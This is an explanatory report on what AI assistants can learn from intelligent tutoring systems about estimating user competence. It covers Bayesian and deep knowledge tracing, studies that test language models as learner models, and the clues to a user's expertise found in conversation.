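# Lessons from intelligent tutoring systems for AI assistants that model and adapt to their users

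## How tutoring systems work and how general assistants differ

An intelligent tutoring system is software that follows a student's work on problems step by step, gives feedback and hints, and chooses the next exercise based on an estimate of what the student knows. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson trace the idea to the early 1970s, when a few researchers tried to imitate private human tutors with artificial intelligence. A general assistant is a chatbot or agent built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text). It answers open-ended requests on any subject, and teaching is only one of its uses.

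Tutoring systems and general assistants can both adapt to the person using them. To do so, they need a user model, which is whatever the system stores or computes about the person in order to adapt. Tutoring researchers usually call this a student model. Its most important part for this report is the competence estimate, which covers how much someone knows or can do in a given subject. Tutoring researchers have worked on such estimates for more than thirty years, mostly with exercises and answer keys they wrote themselves, whereas assistants now make them during ordinary conversation.

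Much of the tutoring research comes from one family of systems, the Cognitive Tutors. A group at Carnegie Mellon University began building them in the early 1980s, both to teach programming and mathematics and to test a psychological theory of how people acquire skills. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) reports that by the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 schools in 14 American states were using the group's algebra and geometry courses. Students typically used the software two days a week and spent the other days on group work and lessons with their teacher.

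### One exercise in a Cognitive Tutor

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes a short lesson on scatterplots for students aged about 12 to 14. A scatterplot shows each pair of values as a dot on a graph, so readers can see how two quantities relate. The students watched a narrated slide presentation on the ideas one day, then spent two class periods working through problems in the tutor.

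In each problem, the student gets a table of data and a question, and has to draw a scatterplot that answers the question. The table might list brands of peanut butter with a quality rating for each. It also contains irrelevant columns, which the student has to leave off the graph. Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe an early version of the tutor in *A formative evaluation of a tutor for scatterplot generation*. The student types a variable name into a blank beside each axis, then chooses each axis's range and label spacing, and finally clicks on the graph to place the points. Every problem has at least eight points.

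If the student puts the brand names along the horizontal axis, the entry immediately turns red. Brand is a category with no numerical order, so the student has effectively started a bar graph. Because the designers expected this mistake, the tutor also displays an explanation, which Baker, Corbett and Koedinger quote in *Learning to Distinguish Between Representations of Data*. It says the choice "would be appropriate for a BAR GRAPH" and advises the student to ask for help if unsure what kind of variable the axis needs, but it does not reveal the right variable.

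The tutor can react this way because it contains if-then rules that solve the same problems in the ways students do. Corbett and colleagues give roughly this example from algebra: if the goal is to find X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. After each entry, the program checks whether one of its rules would have produced that action at that point. If so, it accepts the entry. The scatterplot tutor also has rules for typical errors, and it shows the explanation when an entry matches one of them. An entry that matches no rule counts as wrong. This technique is called model tracing.

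A student who is stuck can click for help and get a hint sequence, which starts with a general hint and gets more specific with each click until the tutor gives the answer. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* includes an example from Andes, a tutor for college physics, where the student must draw the acceleration of an elevator. The first hint points out that the elevator is slowing down. The second states the principle that a slowing object accelerates opposite to its velocity, and the third applies the principle to this elevator, which is moving downward. The last, which tutoring researchers call the bottom-out hint, tells the student to draw the vector straight up. This hint keeps students from staying stuck on a step, and a student who reads it carefully can treat it as a worked example.

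Each step in a problem draws on a particular skill, such as choosing a suitable scale, and the tutor stores a probability that the student has that skill. A right answer on the first try raises the probability and a wrong one generally lowers it, by a formula that allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. A step finished only with help does not raise the probability, and Koedinger and Aleven explain in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* that the same skill will come up again so that the student can show it unaided. Students can see these estimates on the screen as a row of bars called a skill meter.

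When a student finishes the graph, a standard Cognitive Tutor uses these probabilities to pick a next problem that exercises the weak skills. The early scatterplot tutor instead gave everyone the same problems in the same order. A later version went further than the standard design in one respect. Once a student had mastered a step, the tutor filled it in as a worked example and left only the parts still to learn.

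### Parts, loops and terms

A tutoring system has four components. The subject model holds the rules for solving problems and the list of skills. The student model holds the estimates for one student. A teaching policy uses both to determine when to hint and what to set next, and the interface is the screen on which the student works. The interface also affects how well the tutor can diagnose mistakes. Providing a blank for each axis variable makes the student commit to a choice that would otherwise stay in their head, and lets the tutor identify what a wrong entry was meant to be. Andes lets students type any equation into any box, so it often cannot identify which equation a wrong entry was meant to be. VanLehn describes this as a general tradeoff, in which giving students more freedom makes a tutor less able to diagnose their failures.

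VanLehn also gives the standard description of how tutors behave over time, which consists of two loops. The inner loop runs once for every step within a problem and handles marking, hints and updates to the tutor's estimates of what the student knows. The outer loop runs once for every problem and selects the next one. A lot of educational software has only an outer loop. It sets a problem, checks the final answer and moves on. VanLehn reserves "intelligent" for systems that also have an inner loop. In the outer loop, some tutors let students choose from a menu, some follow a fixed order, and the Algebra Cognitive Tutor looks for a problem that combines many skills the student has already mastered with a few new ones.

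In this literature, a *skill* (technically, a "knowledge component") is the smallest unit of knowledge that a tutor tracks. It can be a fact or concept as well as a procedure. Koedinger and Aleven equate it roughly with the knowledge that a single step requires. How finely designers divide skills depends partly on what they want the tutor to comment on. Getting from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 can count as one skill, or as several if the tutor is supposed to catch rounding errors. Designers can also use student data to check whether they have divided the skills correctly. If students learn something as a unit, the time they need for it should fall smoothly with each use, say from 50 seconds to 25 and then to 12. A jagged curve suggests that the skill is poorly defined.

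*Mastery learning* means that a student stays in a unit until the estimated probability that they know each of its skills passes a threshold, which is 0.95 in Cognitive Tutors. Some students therefore finish with far fewer problems than others. The early scatterplot tutor had no such rule, and its students spent 48% of their time plotting points, although estimates that Baker and colleagues compiled afterwards gave every student a probability of at least 0.99 of knowing that skill after four points. They would have done better to spend the time on choosing a scale, which many of them kept getting wrong.

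Baker and colleagues define *gaming the system* as getting correct answers and moving through the curriculum by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. Some students click quickly through the hints until the answer appears, which is also called hint abuse. Others enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepts an answer. Neither breaks a rule, so the researchers distinguish gaming from cheating, but students who frequently game the system tend to learn less. A patient student can get through the curriculum this way even under mastery learning, where only first tries earn credit, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and because teachers move slow students on to keep them with the class.

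### What a tutor has that an assistant lacks

Nearly everything in the scatterplot lesson depends on problems written in advance. VanLehn estimates that a semester's course with mastery learning may need 500 of them, and a Cognitive Tutor has a record of the skills each one exercises. A general assistant receives requests from its users that nobody has analysed in advance, and a single message can combine questions about tax law and spreadsheet formulas.

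The tutor also has an answer key, or rules that can generate one, although experts may disagree about the answers. When Sherlock, a tutor for repairing avionics equipment, was developed, instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repairs were correct, because instructors at one base cared more about saving time and those at the other about saving parts. Its designers settled for messages of the form "some experts would do Y instead". Still, someone can decide what counts as right within a lesson. An assistant gets requests for wedding speeches and business plans, which have no answer key. A current model may well answer a mathematics or programming question correctly, but the user has usually not attempted an answer for it to mark. People mostly ask an assistant questions, and a question is poor evidence of what someone knows. A person who asks what a standard deviation is may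 never have met the term, may want a neat wording for a slide, or may be testing the assistant.

Tutoring systems also work from a list of skills. Each estimate a tutor makes is about a specific skill, such as choosing a scale, and the designers can check that skill's label against data as described above. No comparable list exists for the whole range of subjects that people bring to a general assistant, so an assistant that treats someone as "a beginner" has not specified which skills the person lacks.

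Repetition is just as important. A student using the scatterplot tutor plots at least eight points in every problem, so a single slip hardly matters. An assistant may get only one question about probate law from a given person in ten years. VanLehn notes that even in a tutor, a success rate of one half can mean one success and one failure or twenty of each, and that these are very different amounts of evidence. On most subjects a user raises, an assistant will have evidence closer to the first case.

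The last difference is purpose, and it probably does the most to make tutoring methods unsuitable for general assistants. Corbett and colleagues write that the student model in a Cognitive Tutor serves more to change what the student knows than to suit the student's preferences or help the student perform efficiently with their present knowledge. Student, teacher and designer have all agreed to that purpose, at least officially, and this entitles the tutor to withhold help. VanLehn reports as common wisdom that a tutor should refuse a hint, even to a student who asks, if the student could get the step right by thinking hard enough. The same policy would be absurd for someone who needs a letter to the landlord by five o'clock. Going straight for the answer, a misuse of tutors known as gaming the system, is what most people reasonably do with an assistant.

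### What an assistant has instead

An assistant takes free text, so users can explain what they have already tried, mention that they are nurses or second-year students, and object when an explanation misses the point. This is much richer information than a tutoring system can collect from a blank beside an axis. AutoTutor, which also taught college physics, let students type answers in ordinary English too, but it compared each answer with a stored list of the correct ideas and common errors for that question. An assistant has no such list, so it is at the far end of VanLehn's tradeoff, with the most freedom for the user and the least control over what an utterance can show.

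A general assistant also covers any subject, but its replies are less consistent. Mishra, McNamara and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that tutoring systems suit well-defined subjects where precision counts, while language models suit open-ended and exploratory questions. They worry most about variability, since the same prompt can produce different feedback on the same student essay, and small changes of wording can change the reply. Most of their evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, and later models are much more accurate, but the concern about consistency doesn't depend on accuracy alone. A tutoring system fills in a fixed template, so two students who make the same error at the same step get the same hint. An assistant writes each reply afresh, and whatever it has gathered about the user can affect any part of that reply.

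Many assistants keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. Tutoring systems also keep records between sessions, but VanLehn calls the student model "nothing more than a fancy grade book", which is fair because it holds skill estimates and perhaps a test score or a college major. An assistant's memory can include the user's job, an illness or a remark made in a bad mood, and what the assistant infers about the user in one subject can affect its answers in another.

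Finally, users bring their own purposes, and these change. The same person may want a finished script on Monday and an explanation of how it works on Tuesday. Unlike a tutoring system, an assistant has to find out which the user wants before any estimate of their competence is useful, because a beginner who wants to learn needs quite different help from one who wants the job done.

Two questions remain. The first is which of the tutors' methods still work without prepared exercises, an answer key and a shared aim of learning. The second is what harm comes from inferring competence at all. If a tutor underestimates a student's skill, the student does some unnecessary practice and can see why from the bars on the screen. The same mistake in an assistant can change the content of an answer about medicine or money, and the reader may have no way to notice.

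## Estimating skill from scored answers

The skill bars in a Cognitive Tutor are calculated with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) described in *Knowledge tracing*. Knowledge tracing means updating an estimate of a person's skills after each answer. The Bayesian version does this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching overview, still calls Bayesian knowledge tracing the most widely used tracing method in large systems. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and most of the method's failures are easiest to understand from the arithmetic.

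### The calculation

The method handles each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows it or does not. The tutor cannot observe which, so it works with the stored probability, here called P, that the student knows the skill. Corbett and colleagues give each skill four parameters:

- the starting probability that the student already knows the skill before first using it in the tutor, perhaps from class
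- the learning probability T that a student who does not know the skill learns it at any one opportunity to use it
- the guess probability G of a right answer from a student who does not know the skill
- the slip probability S of a wrong answer from a student who does

Each answer leads to two steps of calculation. The tutor first applies Bayes' theorem. After a right answer, the probability that the student already knew the skill becomes

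P × (1 − S) ÷ [P × (1 − S) + (1 − P) × G]

The part before the division sign is the chance that the student knew the skill and did not slip. The part after it adds the chance that the student did not know the skill and guessed. After a wrong answer the formula is

P × S ÷ [P × S + (1 − P) × (1 − G)]

The tutor then allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the attempt. If Q is the result of the first step, the new estimate is

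Q + (1 − Q) × T

T, the probability that a student learns the skill at each practice opportunity, is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The classic version of Bayesian knowledge tracing also assumes that a student who has learned a skill never forgets it. That simplification is reasonable for a few weeks of algebra, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that keeps a user's details for years.

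The same parameters predict the next answer, which will be right with probability P × (1 − S) + (1 − P) × G. Researchers usually test a tracing model on this prediction because they cannot check knowledge directly.

Designers set the four parameters in advance by finding the values that best reproduce the right and wrong answers of a representative group of students who have already worked through the curriculum. A new student's initial estimate is therefore based on other students' answers. Cognitive Tutors partly correct for this by starting each section with a small fixed set of problems, then scaling all four parameters up or down for each student based on their total errors so far. Students practice until P reaches the 0.95 mastery threshold for every skill in the section, and there is no separate exam.

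### A worked example

Suppose a skill has a starting probability of 0.30, and the probabilities of learning, slipping and guessing are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. A student gets the first step right. The chance that the student knew the skill and didn't slip is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance that the student didn't know it and guessed right is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The probability that the student knew the skill is therefore 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66. Learning adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which raises the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98, at which point the tutor stops giving practice on the skill.

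If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.15. A wrong answer after three right ones has much less effect, lowering the estimate only from 0.98 to 0.89, because by then a slip is the more likely explanation.

If students can copy the answer, and someone without the skill therefore has a 0.80 chance of getting it right, the first right answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to only 0.39. The learning step alone would have raised it to 0.37, so the answer itself added only about 0.02. At this guess rate, a student needs fourteen right answers in a row to pass 0.95, and much of that increase comes from the assumption that students learn from practice.

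A tutor that does not account for the copying does far worse. It keeps the guess probability at 0.20, and after three copied answers it estimates a 0.98 probability that the student knows the skill. Once students can get answers elsewhere, a correct answer no longer distinguishes those who know the skill from those who don't.

To deal with this, tutoring systems credit only first tries and usually count a request for help as a wrong answer, as *KT Learning Lab 1* explains. Counting help this way can underestimate a student's skill. In the example, a student who has reached 0.69 and then opens one hint out of caution drops back to 0.30. In a lesson, that means doing a few extra problems. The rule also works only when the help comes from the tutor, because the tutor has no record of help from a friend's notebook or an assistant in another browser window.

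When a user pastes in a working program, a general assistant usually can't reliably tell whether the user, a colleague or another assistant wrote it. By Bayes' theorem, how much the program should change the estimate of the user's skill depends on how likely someone without the skill would be to present the same program. That likelihood is now high for most ordinary code and prose, so the program should change the estimate very little.

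### Different parameters, same average

The calculations above assumed that the four parameters were known. In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) showed how much can go wrong when estimating them. They constructed three sets of parameters for one skill, all with learning at 0.10 and slip at 0.05. The table shows where the sets differ. Its last two rows follow from the formulas above.

| | No guessing | Some guessing | Much guessing |
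|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Share of a class right at the first practice | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Chance that a student who got the first one right gets the next one right | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

All three parameter sets also predict the same class average at every later practice, rising at the same pace towards 95%. But the set with no guessing implies that more than half the class knew the skill at the start, while the set with a lot of guessing implies that almost nobody did. Beck and Chang calculate that a tutor would declare mastery after 24 practices using the no-guessing parameters and after 32 using the high-guessing ones. They conclude that no amount of performance data alone can determine what students know.

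*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that the class average depends on only three quantities: the ceiling it approaches, the initial gap below that ceiling, and the speed at which the gap closes. The model's four parameters can't be determined from these three quantities, because different parameter values can produce the same average. For example, a high starting probability of knowing the skill with little guessing can produce the same gap as a low one with a lot of guessing.

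Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) argue in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that this is not strictly an identifiability problem, in which no amount of data could separate the candidates, because the full model has a unique solution under mild conditions. The table's last row suggests why. The three sets match for the class as a whole but differ sharply for individual students, so a long enough record of each student's right and wrong answers, in order, can distinguish them.

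They seem right on the theory, but with real data the software can still fit the wrong parameter values. Beck and Chang used data from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words aloud to a reading tutor with speech recognition. Each of 3,532 different words counted as a skill. Ordinary fitting implied that children would need 302 practices to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". Beck and Chang then added a few imaginary observations for each parameter, based on a rough idea of how learning normally goes. If a word had plenty of real data, that data could override the imaginary observations. The estimates fell to 24, 16 and 15.

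Predictions hardly changed. AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, went from 0.614 to 0.620, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore predict answers about as well as another while implying absurd things about knowledge. Using simulated students, *Better Model, Worse Predictions* similarly warns that, in another family of student models, it can be misleading to pick the model that predicts best and then read its parameters as evidence of learning.

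Fitting can also give parameters values that contradict their intended meaning. If the guess probability comes out higher than the chance that a knowledgeable student answers correctly, every right answer lowers the estimate of the student's skill. Designers guard against this by limiting parameter values, as in the Cognitive Tutor code, which caps the guess probability at 0.30.

### Badly drawn skills

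The calculation also takes the designers' list of skills as given. If one label covers both reading a scale and choosing one, a student who can only read scales will get some steps right and others wrong, and the tutor will treat the difference as luck. If two labels name the same ability, the tutor will use only part of the evidence for each estimate and make the student prove the same thing twice.

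*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) suggests how much the grouping of exercises into skills matters. It used a program that looks for groups of exercises in which students' accuracy improves steadily with practice. On records from a college engineering course, a Bayesian tracer reached an AUC of 0.81 with groups built from the individual exercises, compared with 0.73 when the program started from the skill labels. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports that automatically discovered skills performed as well as a larger set of expert-drawn ones on a real dataset.

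So software can repair a poor list if many people have attempted the same exercises. The engineering data contained 189,297 answers from 333 students to 1,223 exercises. An assistant's users do not work through a common set of exercises, so software has nothing comparable to regroup.

### Students who never reach mastery

With the example parameters, the estimate for a student who gets every answer wrong falls to 0.15, then to about 0.11, and stays there. It cannot go lower because the calculation includes a one-in-ten chance of learning at each attempt. The calculation cannot represent a student for whom practice is not working, so the tutor just sets another problem.

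Researchers say a student is wheel spinning, like a car stuck in snow, when the student keeps practicing a skill without mastering it. Wan and Beck, in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, use the usual threshold of ten practices. They cite earlier counts of wheel spinning in 31% of student-skill pairs in one tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for schools. In their own year of ASSISTments data, they found it in about 20%. The true figure is probably higher, because they counted three right answers in a row as mastery, which they admit is a weak standard.

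Among students in the bottom fifth for knowledge of the prerequisite skills, half of the attempts to learn a new skill ended in wheel spinning, compared with a tenth in the top fifth. But when Wan and Beck replaced the prerequisites with two skills chosen at random, their prediction model did about as well. Some of the gap may therefore reflect general ability, diligence or support at home, which reteaching the prerequisites would not change.

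Stuck students can also affect everyone else's estimates. Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning* notes that including their records when fitting the model can lower the average learning rate. Doroudi and Brunskill's *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019) adds that wrong assumptions about how students learn can make Bayesian knowledge tracing inequitable between groups.

An assistant has a similar problem. If the user keeps failing to follow explanations pitched at the level the assistant's estimate suggests, the estimate alone gives no signal to try something else, so a simple count of failed attempts would work better.

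### Gamed data

Students who game the system produce answers that overstate or understate their knowledge. A student who clicks through to the bottom-out hint and copies the answer from it may look competent if the system credits it, and then gets problems that are too hard. A student who enters answers at random looks weak and gets practice they may not need.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, tried to measure the damage by adding simulated gaming to real records. They used 942,752 records from 1,709 ASSISTments students and 240,237 actions by 59 students in an algebra Cognitive Tutor. They contaminated 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data, then fitted three kinds of tracing model (a Bayesian model, a regression on the amount of practice, and a neural network of the kind described in the next part) and tested each on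 unaltered records.

Random errors did by far the most harm, cutting AUC by 15.2% on average, which would lower an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.64. Simulated hint abuse cut AUC by 1.83%, and trying answers until the tutor accepted one made almost no difference.

Hint abuse may still be harmful despite this result. The test records contained no gaming, so the experiment measured how much one group's gaming worsens predictions about other students. It did not measure how wrong the tutor is about the students who game, even though the tutor uses its estimates of their skill to choose their next problem. Liu and colleagues looked only at AUC and leave mastery estimates to future work. They suspect that the Bayesian model's guess and slip parameters absorb some of the gaming, which would keep the predictions respectable and hide the problem.

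The simulation of guessing was also crude. It changed right answers to wrong ones and set the response time to one second, but none of the three models used response times. A tutor that used them could discount many of these answers, and researchers have built gaming detectors that rely on such clues.

### Deep knowledge tracing

In December 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues presented deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four parameters with a recurrent neural network, a network that carries a running summary of earlier inputs from step to step. The network takes in a student's whole history in order. Each input is a skill label and whether the answer was right. After each input, the network outputs the probability of a right answer for each skill in the list. Training adjusts the network's connections so that its output for the next skill matches whether the student got that answer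 right.

The version of deep knowledge tracing that Khajah and colleagues describe has about 250,000 parameters for 50 skills, compared with 200 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. On a standard set of ASSISTments records, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86, a 25% gain over the best earlier result. Their work attracted academic interest and press inquiries.

Khajah and colleagues found that some of the neural network's gain came from the scoring. The original comparison gave Bayesian tracing an AUC of 0.67, probably because it averaged separate scores for each skill but pooled all the answers for the neural network. When they pooled the answers for both, classic Bayesian tracing reached 0.73. They estimate that this accounts for almost a third of the reported difference.

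The rest of the advantage was real, and they looked for its source in four patterns that the classic calculation, which treats each skill in isolation, cannot capture. Recent answers predict the next one better than old answers. The order in which students mix skills affects how well they learn them. Some skills resemble each other. Students who do well on early skills also tend to do well on later ones, whatever the skills are (the correlation is 0.39). A neural network can learn all four patterns from the data.

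They then added three extensions from earlier research, some of it their own, to the Bayesian model: a probability of forgetting, automatic regrouping of exercises, and a general ability for each student that shifts the guess and slip probabilities. Adding forgetting alone raised the ASSISTments score to 0.83 and closed another half of the original gap. It helps because the model can then represent a run of mistakes as the loss of a skill, whereas the classic version can represent it only as a series of slips or as proof that the student never knew the skill.

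The extended model and the network performed similarly on the other datasets, scoring 0.75 and 0.76 respectively on the engineering course, 0.85 and 0.84 on Spanish exercises, and 0.80 and 0.75 on simulated students. Khajah and colleagues split each real dataset into training and test students only once, so differences of 0.01 mean little. Their conclusion that the two methods perform about equally well looks sound, and later work is consistent with it. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, found that replacing part of the network with something simpler could improve its predictions. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports that an extended Bayesian model came within 0.04 AUC of the best available models on seven of eight real datasets.

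Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network has one clear practical advantage, which is that nobody had to work out in advance that forgetting or general ability mattered. But its internal state is a list of 200 activation values with no obvious meaning, whereas a Bayesian estimate of 0.98 for choosing a scale is a claim that a teacher can dispute. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that classic Bayesian tracing has extensive evidence of predicting students' results on later tests outside the tutor. Studies of deep tracers had mostly checked predictions of the next answer inside it. *DIKT* (2026) still describes most deep models as storing knowledge in hidden vectors tuned to predict the next response.

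An assistant needs to know what a person understands in order to adapt an explanation, and this matters more than improving AUC by a few hundredths. A model can predict the next quiz answer well from the question's difficulty and the person's general record, with very little information about the particular gap the explanation has to fill.

### Language models on the same task

General assistants already run on language models, so an obvious shortcut is to give the model a student's record and ask it to predict the next answer. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments records from 2009–2010. The cleaned data contained about 450,000 answers from 7,981 students, and the researchers tested on 724 students whose records they had kept out of training. The language model was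 Llama 3 8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024. For each earlier answer, the prompt gave the quiz number, the skill name and whether the student was right. The model was instructed to reply with 1 or 0, and the researchers calculated a probability from its internal scores for those two replies.

Deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83. Llama reached 0.69 without further training and 0.77 after further training (fine-tuning) on the student records. Before fine-tuning, it predicted only 20% of the wrong answers. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the deep knowledge tracing model trained in under a minute on a modest one.

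Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each estimate rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. The untuned language model's estimates moved the wrong way 50% of the time, no better than chance. The fine-tuned model's did so 45% of the time, and they moved about two and a half times as far from one answer to the next. The specialised tracer did little better, at 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its updates as stable and directionally correct. The measure slightly overstates the errors of all three models, since an estimate can reasonably rise after a mistake if the student learned from it. Still, a classic Bayesian tracer with sensible parameters never lowers its estimate after a right answer, so wrong-way updates look like a weakness of neural networks generally as well as of language models.

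A fair objection is that the prompt gave the language model almost nothing to read, since "Quiz 3948" is meaningless to a system trained on text. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) addressed this with *Foundational ASSIST*, a dataset that includes the full wording of 3,395 mathematics problems and each student's actual answers. They tested four larger open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, all released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each model received at least 50 of a student's earlier answers before each prediction, and none was fine-tuned.

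The models predicted whether students would succeed hardly better than chance, with AUC between 0.51 and 0.56. The best model was right 56.2% of the time on a sample where always predicting success would have scored 51.3%. Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 made no real difference. Llama 3.3 had the most lopsided accuracy, at 85.4% when the student succeeded and only 12.6% when the student failed, so a tutor that relied on it would miss most of the students who needed help.

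These scores are not directly comparable with those of Hooshyar and colleagues. The models gave only yes-or-no replies, so their AUC does not reflect how confident they were, and Worden and colleagues did not run a specialised tracer on the same sample. ASSISTments also marks an answer wrong if the student first asked for a hint or revealed the solution. The models therefore had to predict who would ask for help as well as who could do the problem. This contaminates the evidence in the same way as in the worked example.

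In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, a 2026 conference paper on educational data mining, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested specialised knowledge-tracing models and language models on the same task. They showed every model the first ten answers from each of 1,600 students on an online learning platform, then made 40 predictions per student. The specialised models were deep knowledge tracing, a more recent design called SAKT, and their own SemKT, which also uses the wording of the questions. The language models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5 7B and a one-billion-parameter Llama, all small models from 2024 or 2025. The F1 score in the table gives equal weight to predicting correct and incorrect answers, so it penalises a model that always predicts success.

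| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per student | Yearly cost for 100,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.674 | 0.23 | $1.73 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.669 | 0.10 | $0.75 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.650 | 0.09 | $0.68 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 | 128 | $1,230 |
| Always predicting success | 66.5% | 0.400 | – | – |
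| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | 0.533 | 3,299 | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.579 | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B | 33.5% | 0.251 | 1,599 | $11,991 |

Without fine-tuning, none of the language models beat the trivial baseline on accuracy. The smallest one often failed to reply in the required format, and the researchers counted those replies as errors. GPT-4o mini predicted failure too often for a group of students who were right two-thirds of the time, which is roughly the opposite of the mistake Llama 3.3 made in the previous study.

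The speed and cost figures call for some caution. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran the Qwen and Llama models on a cheap machine without a graphics processor, one prediction at a time, which is about the slowest way to run a language model. They also extrapolated the Gemini cost from 200 students. Three of the four researchers work at Eedi, the company behind SemKT. But even the fastest language model took over ten times as long as the slowest tracer, and the cheapest language model cost about 700 times as much as the most expensive tracer, so better hardware would probably not reverse the ranking.

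The accuracy results are harder to apply to current assistants because none of the three studies tested a flagship commercial model, and all the models they tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026. A leading model today could quite possibly do much better with the same histories.

The fine-tuned Llama is probably the most informative row in the table. Training on the answers of 12,800 other students raised the same tiny model from 33.5% to 71.0%, within a percentage point of deep knowledge tracing. Some of that gain came from learning to reply in the right format. Much of the rest presumably came from learning how hard each question is and how students generally do, which no prompt about one person contains. This suggests that much of the specialised tracers' lead comes from the records they train on. A company could collect such records for school mathematics and give the resulting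 estimates to an assistant. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend something similar, in which a tracer tracks what the student knows and a language model writes the explanations. For probate law or spreadsheet formulas, nobody has thousands of scored answers to the same questions, so an assistant has to judge from what the user writes.

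## Estimating expertise from conversation

A user's question can't be marked right or wrong, so to judge expertise from it, an assistant has to compare how likely an expert and a non-expert would each be to write it. Bayes' theorem then works as before. Suppose 10% of the people who ask about probate are lawyers, and lawyers are three times as likely as other people to use a certain technical term. One use of that term raises the probability that the writer is a lawyer from 10% to 25%.

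Nobody has reliable ratios of this kind for ordinary conversation, and the few measurements that come close suggest that most clues are weak.

### Clues in what people write

Vocabulary is the most obvious clue to a user's expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) proposes judging expertise from sentence length, jargon and a language model's rating of the query. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, collected data that show how well such clues indicate expertise. They recruited people online to chat with a shopping assistant and find a product that matched a short story about a buyer's needs. Each person shopped in one of five categories, which included laptops and bicycles, after taking a test of 30 factual statements about that category. The researchers called the bottom fifth of scorers novices and the top fifth experts.

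Experts wrote longer messages than novices (an average of 17 words versus 14), and bicycle experts wrote about brakes and motors while novices asked for something good. But specific features made up similar shares of the needs each group expressed, 62.6% for experts and 59.8% for novices (the rest described what the product was for). An expert's need was therefore only about 1.05 times as likely as a novice's to be a specific feature. Starting from even odds, ten such needs in a row would raise the probability that the user is an expert to only 61%.

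Language models that read the whole transcripts and chose among three expertise levels were right 21% to 52% of the time. The best score came from a small model trained on 310 of the 515 conversations, which mostly answered "intermediate". If the test conversations had the mix of levels that the researchers' definitions imply, answering "intermediate" every time would have scored about 60%. The two models that were prompted without being trained for the task, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones, but a stronger model would still have only the same few words to work from.

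Jargon can be a misleading sign of expertise. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, note that experts often simplify a question to save time, while novices borrow technical terms they don't fully understand. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, add that anyone can paste a jargon-heavy question from the web. An assistant can also mistake fluent or formal English for ability, when it may only reflect a person's schooling or first language.

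Errors are better evidence of how much a user knows. A person who asks which telescope to buy "because a bigger aperture zooms in more" reveals a specific misconception, much as a student does by giving a wrong answer to a tutoring system. But most questions contain no claim that could be wrong, so the absence of errors is very weak evidence of expertise.

The number of follow-up questions is an ambiguous sign of expertise. The novices in the shopping study asked for clarification more often, yet the experts had slightly longer conversations because they kept refining what they wanted. The content of the questions is more useful, since a user who asks "Does that hold at the same focal ratio?" probably knows more than one who asks "What is aperture?"

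A user's stated background is usually true, but it is evidence of expertise only in that field. Cao and Huang give the example of a computer science PhD student who is a novice in physics but uses the right terms when asking about quantum computing.

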